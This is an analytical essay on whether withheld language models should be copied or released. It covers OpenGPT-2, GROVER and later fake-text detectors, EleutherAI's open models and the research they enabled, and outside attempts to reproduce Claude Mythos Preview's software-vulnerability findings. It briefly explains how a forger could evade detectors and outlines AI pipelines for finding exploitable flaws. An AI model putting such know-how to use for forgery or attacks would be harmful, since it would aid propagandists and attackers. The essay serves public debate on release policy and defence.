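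Gokaslan and Cohen also had a lot of help. Google lent them the chips, GROVER supplied the training code, and OpenAI had published its paper and the program that splits text into tokens. Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, two members of Brown's faculty, put their names to the post. An outsider could have found most of this, but a propagandist would have had to persuade Google to lend him a great many chips or else pay for them. As Howard had pointed out, a government could easily afford that. For a spammer, it was a large bet on a text generator that might turn out like Leahy's. (That barrier was never going to last: Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes the smallest GPT-2 falling to the price in his title.)

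Even if some people can copy a model, the people who would misuse it may not be able to. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's long report, divides potential misusers into people with little skill and few resources, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. OpenAI monitored online forums and found that the people discussing misuse of GPT-2 showed limited technical understanding of machine learning. State agencies could presumably have trained their own copy, but the difficulty of training a model would stop most of the people OpenAI had seen take an interest in misuse.

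Publishing the weights removes the need to train the model. A programmer who could never train GPT-2 may still be able to download it and write a spam tool around it. The students argued that publication would add little because the model was easy to copy, but they had shown this only for people with their training and access to Google's chips. Their post is right that the effort was "not unique", but as far as OpenAI knew, the other groups that had replicated GPT-2 had not released their full-size copies, so spammers could not use them.

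The two students could have made their point by releasing the code and a proper set of scores without publishing the weights. That would have been harder for others to check, but they could have shared the weights with a few researchers for that purpose, as the GROVER team was doing.

### Does release help people detect fake text?

Their second argument was that large language models are the best tool for recognising text that such models write. If so, withholding the models makes that text harder to detect. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

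The evidence came from GROVER, a model that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They followed a practice from computer security, where researchers build an attack to learn how to stop it. They trained GROVER on 120 gigabytes of news articles with the headline, date, author and publication marked. Given a headline and a newspaper's web address, GROVER writes a matching article. Human raters gave propaganda rewritten by GROVER 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, against 2.19 for the human-written originals.

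The researchers then turned GROVER into a detector. They took a slightly earlier snapshot of the same network and trained it further on 5,000 human articles and 5,000 of GROVER's own. Then they tested it on a fresh, evenly mixed set, where guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right 92 per cent of the time. In the abstract they give 73 per cent for the best existing detectors, though in their detailed results no rival gets above about 70 per cent against the largest GROVER:

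| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy against the largest GROVER |
|---|---|---|
| GROVER | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| GROVER | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| GROVER | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% |
| BERT | 110 million | 67.2% |

BERT is a Google model that reads a text in both directions instead of predicting the next word. Much of the gap between 92 and 70 comes from size, since GROVER's largest detector was four times larger than any rival, none of which had more than 355 million parameters. Resemblance to the generator does help, as GROVER still leads by about nine points among the medium-sized detectors and about four among the smallest.

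The resemblance helps because of how generators choose words. To avoid nonsense, GROVER discards the least likely words at each step. In the main setting, it chose among the likeliest words that together made up 96 per cent of the probability. People occasionally use a word from the other 4 per cent. If the model's probabilities matched human usage, the chance that a human text of $n$ tokens contained no such word would be

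$$P(\text{no unlikely word}) = 0.96^n.$$

The chance that a person writes 100 tokens without using an unlikely word is about 1.7 per cent, and for 500 tokens it is about one in 700 million. A long text with no unlikely words therefore probably came from a machine. Models differ over which words are unlikely, so a detector is best at finding this gap when it ranks words the way the generator does. A forger can avoid the gap by keeping the unlikely words, but the text then drifts further from human writing as it gets longer.

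A defender may have very few examples from the model a forger is using. When the GROVER detector was trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest GROVER, it did no better than guessing. Adding articles from the 355-million-parameter version to its training set raised its accuracy to about 78 per cent. This is a good argument for releasing generators, although the generator that helped was a smaller model whose weights the team had already made public. OpenAI had likewise published a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 before the students released theirs.

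OpenAI's detection work partly contradicted GROVER's result. OpenAI built its detector on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, yet the detector was consistently more accurate than a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity that OpenAI fine-tuned for the same job. OpenAI did find that a detector trained on a large GPT-2's output also recognised the smaller models' text, while one trained on a small model's output did worse on the large models' text. This suggests that defenders need text from the large model more than they need to use the model itself as a detector. They still need the weights to study fine-tuning, which had let most of Middlebury's extremist text go undetected by GROVER.

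Later work tested a harder case, in which nobody knows which model wrote the text. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, used a method that needs no examples of fake text. They took a passage $x$, had another model replace some of its words to make $k$ variants $\tilde{x}_i$, and computed

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i),$$

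where $p$ is the probability that the detecting model gives to a text. Machine-written passages tend to lose more probability than human ones when someone changes a few words, so a high $d$ suggests a machine. The researchers tried 23 detecting models on text from 15 generators. They scored each by the chance that it would rank a random machine text above a random human one, so that 0.5 is a coin toss.

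On text from ChatGPT, a detector with 125 million parameters scored 0.81, while a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 0.58 and another model with 6 billion parameters scored 0.45. Mireshghallah and colleagues think this is because large models rate text from other large models as natural but not text from smaller ones, whereas a small model rates both as natural. On average, a generator was still the best detector of its own output, but the best small detector scored only 0.07 lower. The broader claim that large models make the best detectors fails under this method when the source is unknown, as it usually is on the open internet. GROVER's detector learned from thousands of examples, so the two results are compatible. A score of 0.81 is still far too low for a platform to remove fake posts automatically.

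Even where GROVER's result holds, it supports giving a strong generator to people who build defences, which is a narrower policy than giving it to everyone. Zellers explained his team's choice in *Why We Released Grover*, an article for The Gradient. The team had shared the largest model with more than 30 research groups. He thought the danger was limited because GROVER still needed a lot of human direction to stay on message, and because a serious adversary would train something bigger. But he was unhappy with vetting, because it took a great deal of time and his team had made up the rules by itself. He also doubted that an online interface could replace access to the weights, since it would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research. He suggested that a paper's reviewers might vote on whether to release its model.

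OpenAI replied to the detection argument in its November report. It agreed that release helped defence, but pointed out that release "enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". Nobody had measured whether better detection outweighed the help to forgers, and the students offered no estimate.

### What followed

OpenAI responded calmly to the copy. In the same report, it described OpenGPT-2 as a "similar model" that the students published partly to show that doing so was feasible, and it thanked Gokaslan, Cohen and Leahy for their comments on earlier drafts. There is little evidence that the students hastened the release of the full GPT-2, since OpenAI had already announced its plan to release it when the copy appeared.

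Others thought staged release might be worth keeping even though it had not prevented copies of GPT-2. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that it had not been particularly useful for a model this easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Jack Clark of OpenAI similarly argued that researchers would need past examples of how to handle risky work, and that somebody had to create them. This argument from norms had also persuaded Leahy, and a successful copy does not refute it.

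Gokaslan and Cohen described the project in 2020 in *XRDS*, a magazine for computing students. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, later listed the case under "model theft", an odd label, since the students took from OpenAI only what it had published. According to the entry, someone malicious with enough skill and computing could have rebuilt GPT-2 before defenders were ready. The students had made the same inference, which the entry presents as a warning. Its force depends on how many malicious actors had the skill and computing, which neither the students nor the entry establishes.

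The students' dataset, OpenWebText, turned out to matter more than their model. Facebook's researchers used it in developing RoBERTa, the model on which OpenAI based the detector it published alongside the full GPT-2. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* reports that in early 2023 OpenWebText was the most downloaded of some 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face, peaking at about 1.2 million downloads in February. Gokaslan thought it had become a de facto standard because OpenAI never released its own training text. Researchers still use it as a reference point; for example, *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate generated text, cites it.

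## EleutherAI's open models in answer to GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in mid-2020 but withheld the weights and offered the model through an API. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI also licensed it exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company, so it now had a commercial reason to withhold the model, regardless of its views on safety.

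EleutherAI made one of the best-known attempts to rebuild GPT-3. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group in July 2020, about a year after Leahy had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. EleutherAI never built a model of GPT-3's size, but it published several smaller ones, along with the text it had trained them on.

### From a joke on Discord to 20 billion parameters

Leahy told VentureBeat that the project began as "something of a joke". He had suggested on a Discord server that somebody should copy GPT-3, and a few people took him seriously. He still had access to the Google TPUs he had borrowed for GPT-2. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) says the founders didn't expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had nothing better to do. They took the group's name from the Greek for liberty. In *EleutherAI*, the group's account of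 how it worked, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They worked unpaid, and anyone could join the server and read almost all of the discussion.

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers had to assemble their own. They published it as the Pile on 1 January 2021. It contains about 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, roughly twenty times the size of GPT-2's training data. The sources include medical papers, court opinions, patents, computer programs, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Another is OpenWebText2, a successor to the dataset the Brown students had made.

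According to VentureBeat, the EleutherAI team concluded that training a model like GPT-3 on its borrowed TPUs would take more than two years. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing, then offered its GPUs. Neither side paid the other. EleutherAI would publish the weights and thank CoreWeave prominently, and CoreWeave would have an open model for its customers to use. At that point the group hoped to release something close to GPT-3 as early as August 2021, but a worldwide GPU shortage delayed the machines, and it trained smaller models on its TPUs in the meantime.

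| Model | Weights published | Parameters | Share of GPT-3's 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (smaller) | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 billion | 0.7% |
| GPT-Neo (larger) | 21 March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 1.5% |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 3.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion | 11.4% |

The volunteers thought of the two GPT-Neo models as practice and left them on their hard drives for months before publishing them. To their surprise, people downloaded them from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times. EleutherAI reported that GPT-J performed about as well as a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. That suggests the volunteers had largely worked out how to train such a model and mainly lacked the hardware for a bigger one.

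*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes EleutherAI's largest model, which the team trained on 96 of CoreWeave's GPUs. It was almost nine times smaller than GPT-3 but, to the team's knowledge, was the largest dense language model that anyone could download. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The team compared it with a 13-billion-parameter model from Facebook's researchers on 32 tests. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22 and worse on four, and the differences on the other six were too small to show which model was better.

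EleutherAI had almost as much trouble evaluating the model as Leahy had had in 2019. The group first reported that GPT-NeoX-20B did worse than Facebook's model on some standard tests, but a bug in the code that merged the pieces of the network had lowered its scores. In a later retrospective, EleutherAI wrote that scores on one multiple-choice exam also depended heavily on how the tester read off the answers. Comparing the probabilities of the written-out answers, instead of the letters A to D, raised the score by about as much as going from a 6.7-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion-parameter one. An outsider who wants to check a developer's claim therefore needs the developer's test procedure as well as the model.

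### The case for release

By mid-2021, while it was still aiming for a model of GPT-3's size, EleutherAI had given its reasons for release in a post called *Why Release a Large Language Model?* Its main concern was safety research. The group took seriously the possibility that the first AI powerful enough to transform society would be a scaled-up version of existing models, with no new scientific idea. If so, researchers could learn about dangerous future systems by studying present ones. They would need the weights to work out what computations a network performs, which is called interpretability, and they would need large models because some abilities appear only at scale. The group thought it was safe to start because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over.

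This is decent evidence that a model like GPT-3 does not get out of control on its own. It is weaker evidence about what people would do with such a model in private, because outsiders had used GPT-3 only through OpenAI's API.

EleutherAI also said it would not publish the weights of a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what the model might be capable of. Its example was a model with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3, and the post doesn't make clear what the group would do in the very wide range between the two. This limit fits the group's reasoning, but it means an open project has to wait for a closed laboratory to find out whether the next size is safe. It also treats size as a measure of danger, although two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability if one was trained better, as Leahy's GPT-2 had shown.

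The post claims that OpenAI had done more than 99 per cent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI wrote that "the only secret was that it was possible." The paper showed that enlarging a known design could produce such a model, and EleutherAI listed six other large models whose developers had the money to build them. It also expected the most dangerous one per cent of actors to cause over 99 per cent of the harm. The group argued that withholding weights would not stop them, because well-funded actors could train their own models.

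EleutherAI gave no calculation for either figure. Its argument also assumes that the most dangerous actors can afford to train a model. As with the Brown students' copy, this leaves out spammers who could only download one. The group added that if volunteers with donated computing could build a model like GPT-3, just about anyone could. But the volunteers stopped at 20 billion parameters, even with 96 high-end GPUs from a company that wanted the result. This suggests that building a model like GPT-3 was harder than they had supposed.

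EleutherAI sided with Hugh Zhang's 2019 argument about propaganda, calling language models a "Photoshop for text". It thought society had to get better at telling truth from falsehood, and that restricting the models would be security through obscurity, which relies on attackers' ignorance instead of a sound defence. It said companies that sold access through an API could claim to be contributing to safety while giving up little or nothing. Leahy told VentureBeat that anyone who wanted extremist content would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm.

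The phrase "security through obscurity" fits this case badly. It is a warning to people who build defences, whereas a propagandist would use a language model to attack, and making attacks more expensive can reduce their number even if some people can still afford them. Leahy's point about troll farms is better because it is about cost. If people are cheaper than the model, releasing it adds little. But he gave no figures, and Eric Zelikman had worried that a model would make fake popular support cheaper than human labour could.

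In the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Black and colleagues also raise a complaint about fairness: people who oppose release do not propose to give up their own use of language models, only that others do without them. They think companies and governments are far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with a model. That is probably true of any one individual, but a release reaches everyone who might download the weights, so companies and governments should be compared with all of those people together.

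None of this answers the argument Buck Shlegeris used to persuade Leahy in 2019, that publishing even a nearly harmless model could weaken researchers' habit of caution. EleutherAI's limit on unprecedented models is a partial reply, since a group can also set an example by saying where it would stop. Unlike in 2019, OpenAI was now selling access to the model it withheld, which made it harder for outsiders to tell caution from commercial interest.

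### Did the research happen?

Researchers have used the models for years, so it is possible to check whether the models enabled the research that EleutherAI expected. One study concerns privacy, which is at risk because a language model sometimes recites passages from its training text, and these may contain somebody's phone number or address. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how much EleutherAI's models memorise by giving them passages from the Pile with the last 50 tokens removed. A passage counted as memorised if the model reproduced those 50 tokens exactly.

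In their definition, a string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if there is a string $p$ of length $k$ such that

$$[p \,\|\, s] \in D \quad\text{and}\quad f(p) = s,$$

where $D$ is the training data, $\|$ joins two strings, and $f(p)$ is the text that the model writes after $p$ when it always takes the likeliest next token. Nobody can apply this test directly without knowing what is in $D$. An earlier attack on GPT-2, whose training text was not public, had found just 600 memorised examples, which established only that the model had memorised at least 0.00000015 per cent of its data. With the Pile available, Carlini and colleagues could show that GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent.

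Testing the whole Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one GPU, so they used samples. Their main sample deliberately included many passages that occur repeatedly in the Pile. They found three patterns:

- The models reproduced passages more often if the Pile contained more copies of them.
- A longer prompt drew out more memorised text. GPT-J completed 33 per cent of the sampled passages after seeing 50 tokens and 65 per cent after seeing 450.
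- A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of memorised passages by about 19 percentage points.

To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. It completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were predictable anyway, such as number sequences and common phrases.

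This study needed the training data more than the weights. Researchers could have sent prompts and read the replies through an API, but without the data they could not have told which replies were memorised. *Why Release a Large Language Model?* argues for access to models and hardly mentions data, yet the Pile may have been EleutherAI's more unusual contribution. Many developers later published weights without the training text. For example, *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) notes that the full training data is public for GPT-Neo and EleutherAI's later Pythia models, but not for Meta's OPT and first Llama models. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) used the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, partly because researchers could check its output against the Pile.

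Black and colleagues describe a similar result from Razeghi and others, who found in 2022 that GPT-J did better on equations that appear more often in the Pile, which suggests that some of its apparent skill at arithmetic was recall. Black and colleagues saw no reason why GPT-3 should be different, but could not investigate because OpenAI had not released the model's training data.

Other research does need the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model three times on a sentence that should end with the fact:

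1. In a normal run, they recorded the network's internal state at every layer and every token.
2. They then added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one of the recorded states, to see how far the right answer recovered.

The effect of a state $h$ is the difference that restoring it makes to the probability of the right answer $o$:

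$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noisy, } h \text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o).$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. This pointed to a particular part of the network, which Meng and colleagues tested by changing the weights there to insert a different fact. In a standard test with 10,000 records, the edited model gave the inserted answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

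Meng and colleagues could not have restored an internal state or edited a weight through an API that returns only text, so their study strongly supports the argument for publishing weights. It is weaker evidence for the value of EleutherAI's models, because the main experiments used the full-size GPT-2 that OpenAI had released, although Meng and colleagues note that their methods also apply to GPT-J's design. Black and colleagues correctly list the study among the work that public releases had made possible, but OpenAI deserves much of the credit. In follow-up work, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the editing method to a network of a different design and used one of EleutherAI's Pythia models for comparison.

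EleutherAI built Pythia, a family of models from 19 million to 13 billion parameters, specifically for research and published it on 16 December 2022. The release includes snapshots of the models at many stages of training and the order of the training text, so researchers can see when a model develops a behavior and what it had just been trained on. Two papers cited the models within a week. EleutherAI had earlier promised snapshots from partway through the training of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but by the end of 2022 it had received no serious requests. Researchers evidently wanted a set of small models that they could compare and afford to run more than they wanted training snapshots of one large model.

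### From small models to the strongest ones

These studies show that open models led to real research, but EleutherAI's safety argument also requires the findings to hold for much more powerful systems. The memorisation study gives some reason to expect this, since the trend with size was almost perfectly regular across the GPT-Neo family. If the trend continued from GPT-J to the size of GPT-3, memorisation on the same kind of sample would rise by

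$$19 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{175}{6}\right) \approx 28 \text{ percentage points.}$$

That prediction is for a larger GPT-J trained on the Pile. GPT-3 was trained on different text, and Carlini and colleagues warn that comparisons across model families are more complicated.

A study of GPT-3 concluded that showing a model a few worked examples did not improve its score on a particular exam. Black and colleagues later found that such examples considerably helped both their own GPT-NeoX-20B and Facebook's model. The GPT-3 finding did not hold even for models of the same general design and period, and the team advised other researchers not to draw strong conclusions from a single model.

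The gap to the strongest systems of 2026 is far wider. After training those systems to predict the next word, developers train them extensively to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems. The GPT-Neo and Pythia models had no comparable training. A method for finding where a network stores facts may still be useful, because it depends on the network's structure and researchers can test it again on each new design. A finding about how often a small model deceives people would be much less informative about a system that can plan. Small open models are probably better for developing methods than for estimating how dangerous the strongest models are. Someone with access to the strongest models still has to check whether the methods work on them.

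### Who gained access

Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, made the democratic case for open models in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement she wrote in late 2023 for a US Senate forum on AI organised by Senator Chuck Schumer. She said that hundreds of researchers around the world had used the group's models. She also said that open training data let people check whether their own writing was in the dataset, or whether a model had produced something new or copied it. She added that companies with closed models regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the models' limits.

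Biderman's best example was Minerva, a model for mathematics that Google developed in 2022 and did not let mathematicians use. Academics who worked with Google on a follow-up system lost access to it when the project ended. When Biderman told a workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva, a dozen academics thanked her. After the group released its first mathematical models, researchers at more than a dozen universities got in touch. She was asking the government for research money and had good reason to pick favourable cases, but in this case specific people wanted a model for ordinary scientific work and could not get it.

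EleutherAI now says that people have downloaded its models more than 100 million times and that its research has led to over 200 papers. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people gained access, since one user or an automated system can download the same model repeatedly. Some users also had little need for wider access to language models, as most of the team behind the memorisation study worked at Google. Anlatan, a start-up whose product writes stories with its users, built a business on EleutherAI's models.

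Anyone could download GPT-NeoX-20B's weights, but many individuals lacked the hardware to use them. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 40 gigabytes, too much for the memory of an ordinary graphics card. Black and colleagues recommended two top-end gaming cards or one professional card just to run it, and fine-tuning needed considerably more. They acknowledged that wide access to models also required wide access to computing. A university group could probably obtain the necessary hardware.

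Far fewer people could train a new model. Phang and colleagues thank CoreWeave, Google's TPU programme, the image-generation company Stability AI and several other donors for computing or money. Although EleutherAI could choose what to publish, companies decided how large its models could be. CoreWeave's offer cost EleutherAI nothing and gave CoreWeave something to sell, so their interests coincided. The next group may not find a cloud company that wants the model it plans to train.

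EleutherAI's retrospective describes a long lull after GPT-NeoX-20B, when many of the group's volunteer leaders left for jobs elsewhere. Leo Gao and Ben Wang, who had led the work on GPT-J, joined OpenAI, and most of the members with image-model experience went to Stability AI. Biderman came to think that the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. In early 2023, EleutherAI became a non-profit institute with paid staff.

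Biderman concluded that governments should pay for the computing. According to her statement, no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five academic institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. EleutherAI and two partner organisations had by then won time on the US government's largest supercomputer. Public funding would reduce the dependence on companies, though a public body would then have to decide which projects received computing time. EleutherAI made large language models much easier to study, but training one still required a sponsor.

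### Do open models speed up the race?

Some people in AI safety worried less about propaganda than about open models speeding up AI development. Researchers can use the released weights to make models more powerful as well as to make them safer. If open models help make AI more capable, they may bring dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to control them.

Black and colleagues took this seriously and gave two reasons for thinking GPT-NeoX-20B would contribute little to the race. First, the laboratories pushing hardest for new capabilities already had better models; GPT-NeoX-20B was only the 13th-largest dense language model in the world when it was published. Second, the most valuable thing a competitor could learn was that making models larger worked, and OpenAI had already shown that. They expected the release to benefit mainly people with less money and equipment. They added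 that this reasoning depended on the circumstances of this release and that anyone releasing a more powerful model should think carefully about how and when to do so.

The reply is convincing for the weights but less so for everything else EleutherAI published. Good training text saves months of work even for a developer that is far ahead in other ways. CoreWeave reported in 2022 that developers of many cutting-edge models were training them on the Pile, EleutherAI's text dataset. AI21 Labs, which had published only a small version of its text generator in 2019, used the Pile for Jurassic-1, a model much larger than GPT-NeoX-20B.

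A small group can also make discoveries that matter to larger ones. GPT-NeoX-20B kept improving after one full pass through the Pile, so the team continued training it to about 400 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. A few months later, researchers at Google's DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used, and that about 20 tokens per parameter was close to the best use of computing power. EleutherAI realised only afterwards that it had seen a hint of this. Had it understood the result at the time, every laboratory would have learned how to train better models, because the group worked in public. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some information should not be public and that the group could not vet every discussion on its server.

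The reply also complicates the research argument. If GPT-NeoX-20B was too far behind the strongest systems to help the people building them, it may not have helped people trying to make those systems safe either. EleutherAI had argued that some important properties appear only in larger models.

The two claims can both be true. A leading laboratory gains little from a model weaker than its own, but someone studying memorisation or the storage of facts needs only a model that memorises text or stores facts. Black and colleagues made this point, writing that their model was "not the system we need to align" but might serve as a platform for experiments. (To align a system is to make it pursue the goals that people intend.) Both claims hold as long as models well behind the leaders still show the properties that matter for safety, as they did with memorisation. But a dangerous ability that appears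 only in the strongest systems cannot be studied in a weaker model. To study it, an open project would have to catch up with the leaders, and could then no longer say that its models were too weak to speed anyone up.

By the end of 2022, after the release of models such as BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B, the largest public language models had reached GPT-3's size, and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth largest. With others now supplying large models, EleutherAI turned to studying them instead of trying to keep up. One of its current projects is to develop safeguards that still work after someone fine-tunes an open-weight model.

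### Leahy's later course

Leahy was still a co-author of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper in 2022 and worked on its discussion of alignment. In March of that year, he and Sid Black launched Conjecture, an alignment research company. EleutherAI joked in its retrospective that he wanted an organisation where he could legally require employees to put up pictures of geese and not to share "infohazards", meaning information that does harm when it spreads. Limits on sharing information were a real change from EleutherAI's server, where outsiders could read nearly everything.

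Leahy formally stepped down as a leader of EleutherAI in early 2023. In a farewell that EleutherAI published, he wrote that AI was advancing rapidly and that the alignment problem was "still far from being solved", so he was needed elsewhere. He thanked the volunteers warmly and did not describe the releases as a mistake. His new caution is compatible with supporting those releases, because someone can think it reasonable to publish a model well behind the leaders but unwise to publish an idea that would help build the next leading model. He also joined the board of the new EleutherAI institute, which promised to keep its research public.

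## Outside tests of the claims made for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because it wrote plausible text, whereas Anthropic was worried about how well Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and turn them into attacks. Outsiders could not download the model and few could use it, but within days some outsiders were testing whether models already on the market would find the same flaws.

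### The announcement

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working means of using it. Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic also used the name Project Glasswing for the arrangement that gave others access to the model. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to search their own software for flaws, as would more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to fix as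 much as they could first.

OpenAI had also tried to gain time in 2019, but mostly for discussion. The Glasswing partners had a definite job to do with theirs. Once maintainers have repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, that flaw is useless to an attacker, whatever model he later gets. This makes the case for delay stronger than it was for GPT-2, provided that Mythos Preview really could do things that available models could not. If attackers could already find the same flaws with public models, a head start for some fifty organisations would do little for everybody else. (Anthropic widened access to models of this class later in 2026.)

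### What the public could check

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview in 244 pages. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, it was the first such report the company had published without putting the model on general sale.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and giving the model an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." (Nicholas Carlini had earlier led the study of memorisation in EleutherAI's models.) The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then worked on one file each, and a final copy reviewed the reports. A thousand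 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other results. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

The team described a few flaws that maintainers had already repaired. More than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, so it withheld their details and published hashes of some of the reports. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that matches it. When Anthropic eventually releases a report, anyone can check that it is the one the company had in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims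 were difficult to verify.

Anthropic had security contractors review a sample of 198 reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. The critic Davi Ottenheimer later went through Anthropic's updated figures. By his account, the company had then counted 23,019 findings, and people had checked 1,752 of them and judged 90.6 per cent of those to be real. This high rate may not hold for the rest, because the checked reports were only about 8 per cent of the total and came from those the model had rated most serious.

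### Findings, abilities and design

Outsiders could try to reproduce Anthropic's findings, the model's abilities or its design, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. The findings are the specific flaws that Anthropic described. The abilities are what the model can do with code that nobody has yet searched for flaws, including building exploits. The design is the structure of the network, which has no abilities until someone trains it.

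The first tests dealt with the findings. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covered two of these tests, one by the security company AISLE and one by Vidoc, another security company. Despite its headline, the article acknowledged that the tests cast doubt on whether only Mythos Preview had these abilities, not on how well it performed.

### Showing other models the same flaws

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, published the results of a test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* within two days of Anthropic's announcement. AISLE extracted the code containing Anthropic's most prominent example, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. It gave this code to eight models, with some background on what it did, and asked each to assess the code's security. All eight found the flaw. The smallest was an open-weight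 model with 3.6 billion active parameters (those used for any given token) and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one of eight models, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, solved the whole problem, and another came close. One that had rated the FreeBSD flaw perfectly classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concluded that skill in security is "jagged", meaning it does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price, and that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

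A reader, Chase Brower, then tried the repaired FreeBSD code on one of the small models, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and repeated it with six models, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. How much an alarm tells the user depends on the ratio of the two rates:

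$$\frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{flaw})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no flaw})} = \frac{18/18}{12/18} = 1.5$$

An alarm therefore raises the odds of a real flaw by only 50%. If one piece of code in 1,000 had a serious flaw, a search of 1,000 pieces at these rates would produce one correct alarm and about 666 false ones. The false-alarm rate for ordinary code is presumably lower, because repaired code still looks a lot like the flawed version and the prompt encouraged the models to find something. One of the six models raised no false alarms. But the test shows why eight out of eight was less impressive than it first appeared.

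A week after the announcement, Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) reported on two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Vidoc ran them in an open-source coding agent, a program that lets a model read files and use tools. Vidoc told the model which file to examine. The model divided the file into pieces, and a separate agent examined each one. Vidoc tried five of Anthropic's published cases, with three runs per model. Both models reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptographic library, every time. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw. Neither fully reproduced the cases from FFmpeg, which processes video, or wolfSSL, another cryptographic library. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model found a missing check in the right place but was wrong about why it mattered. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

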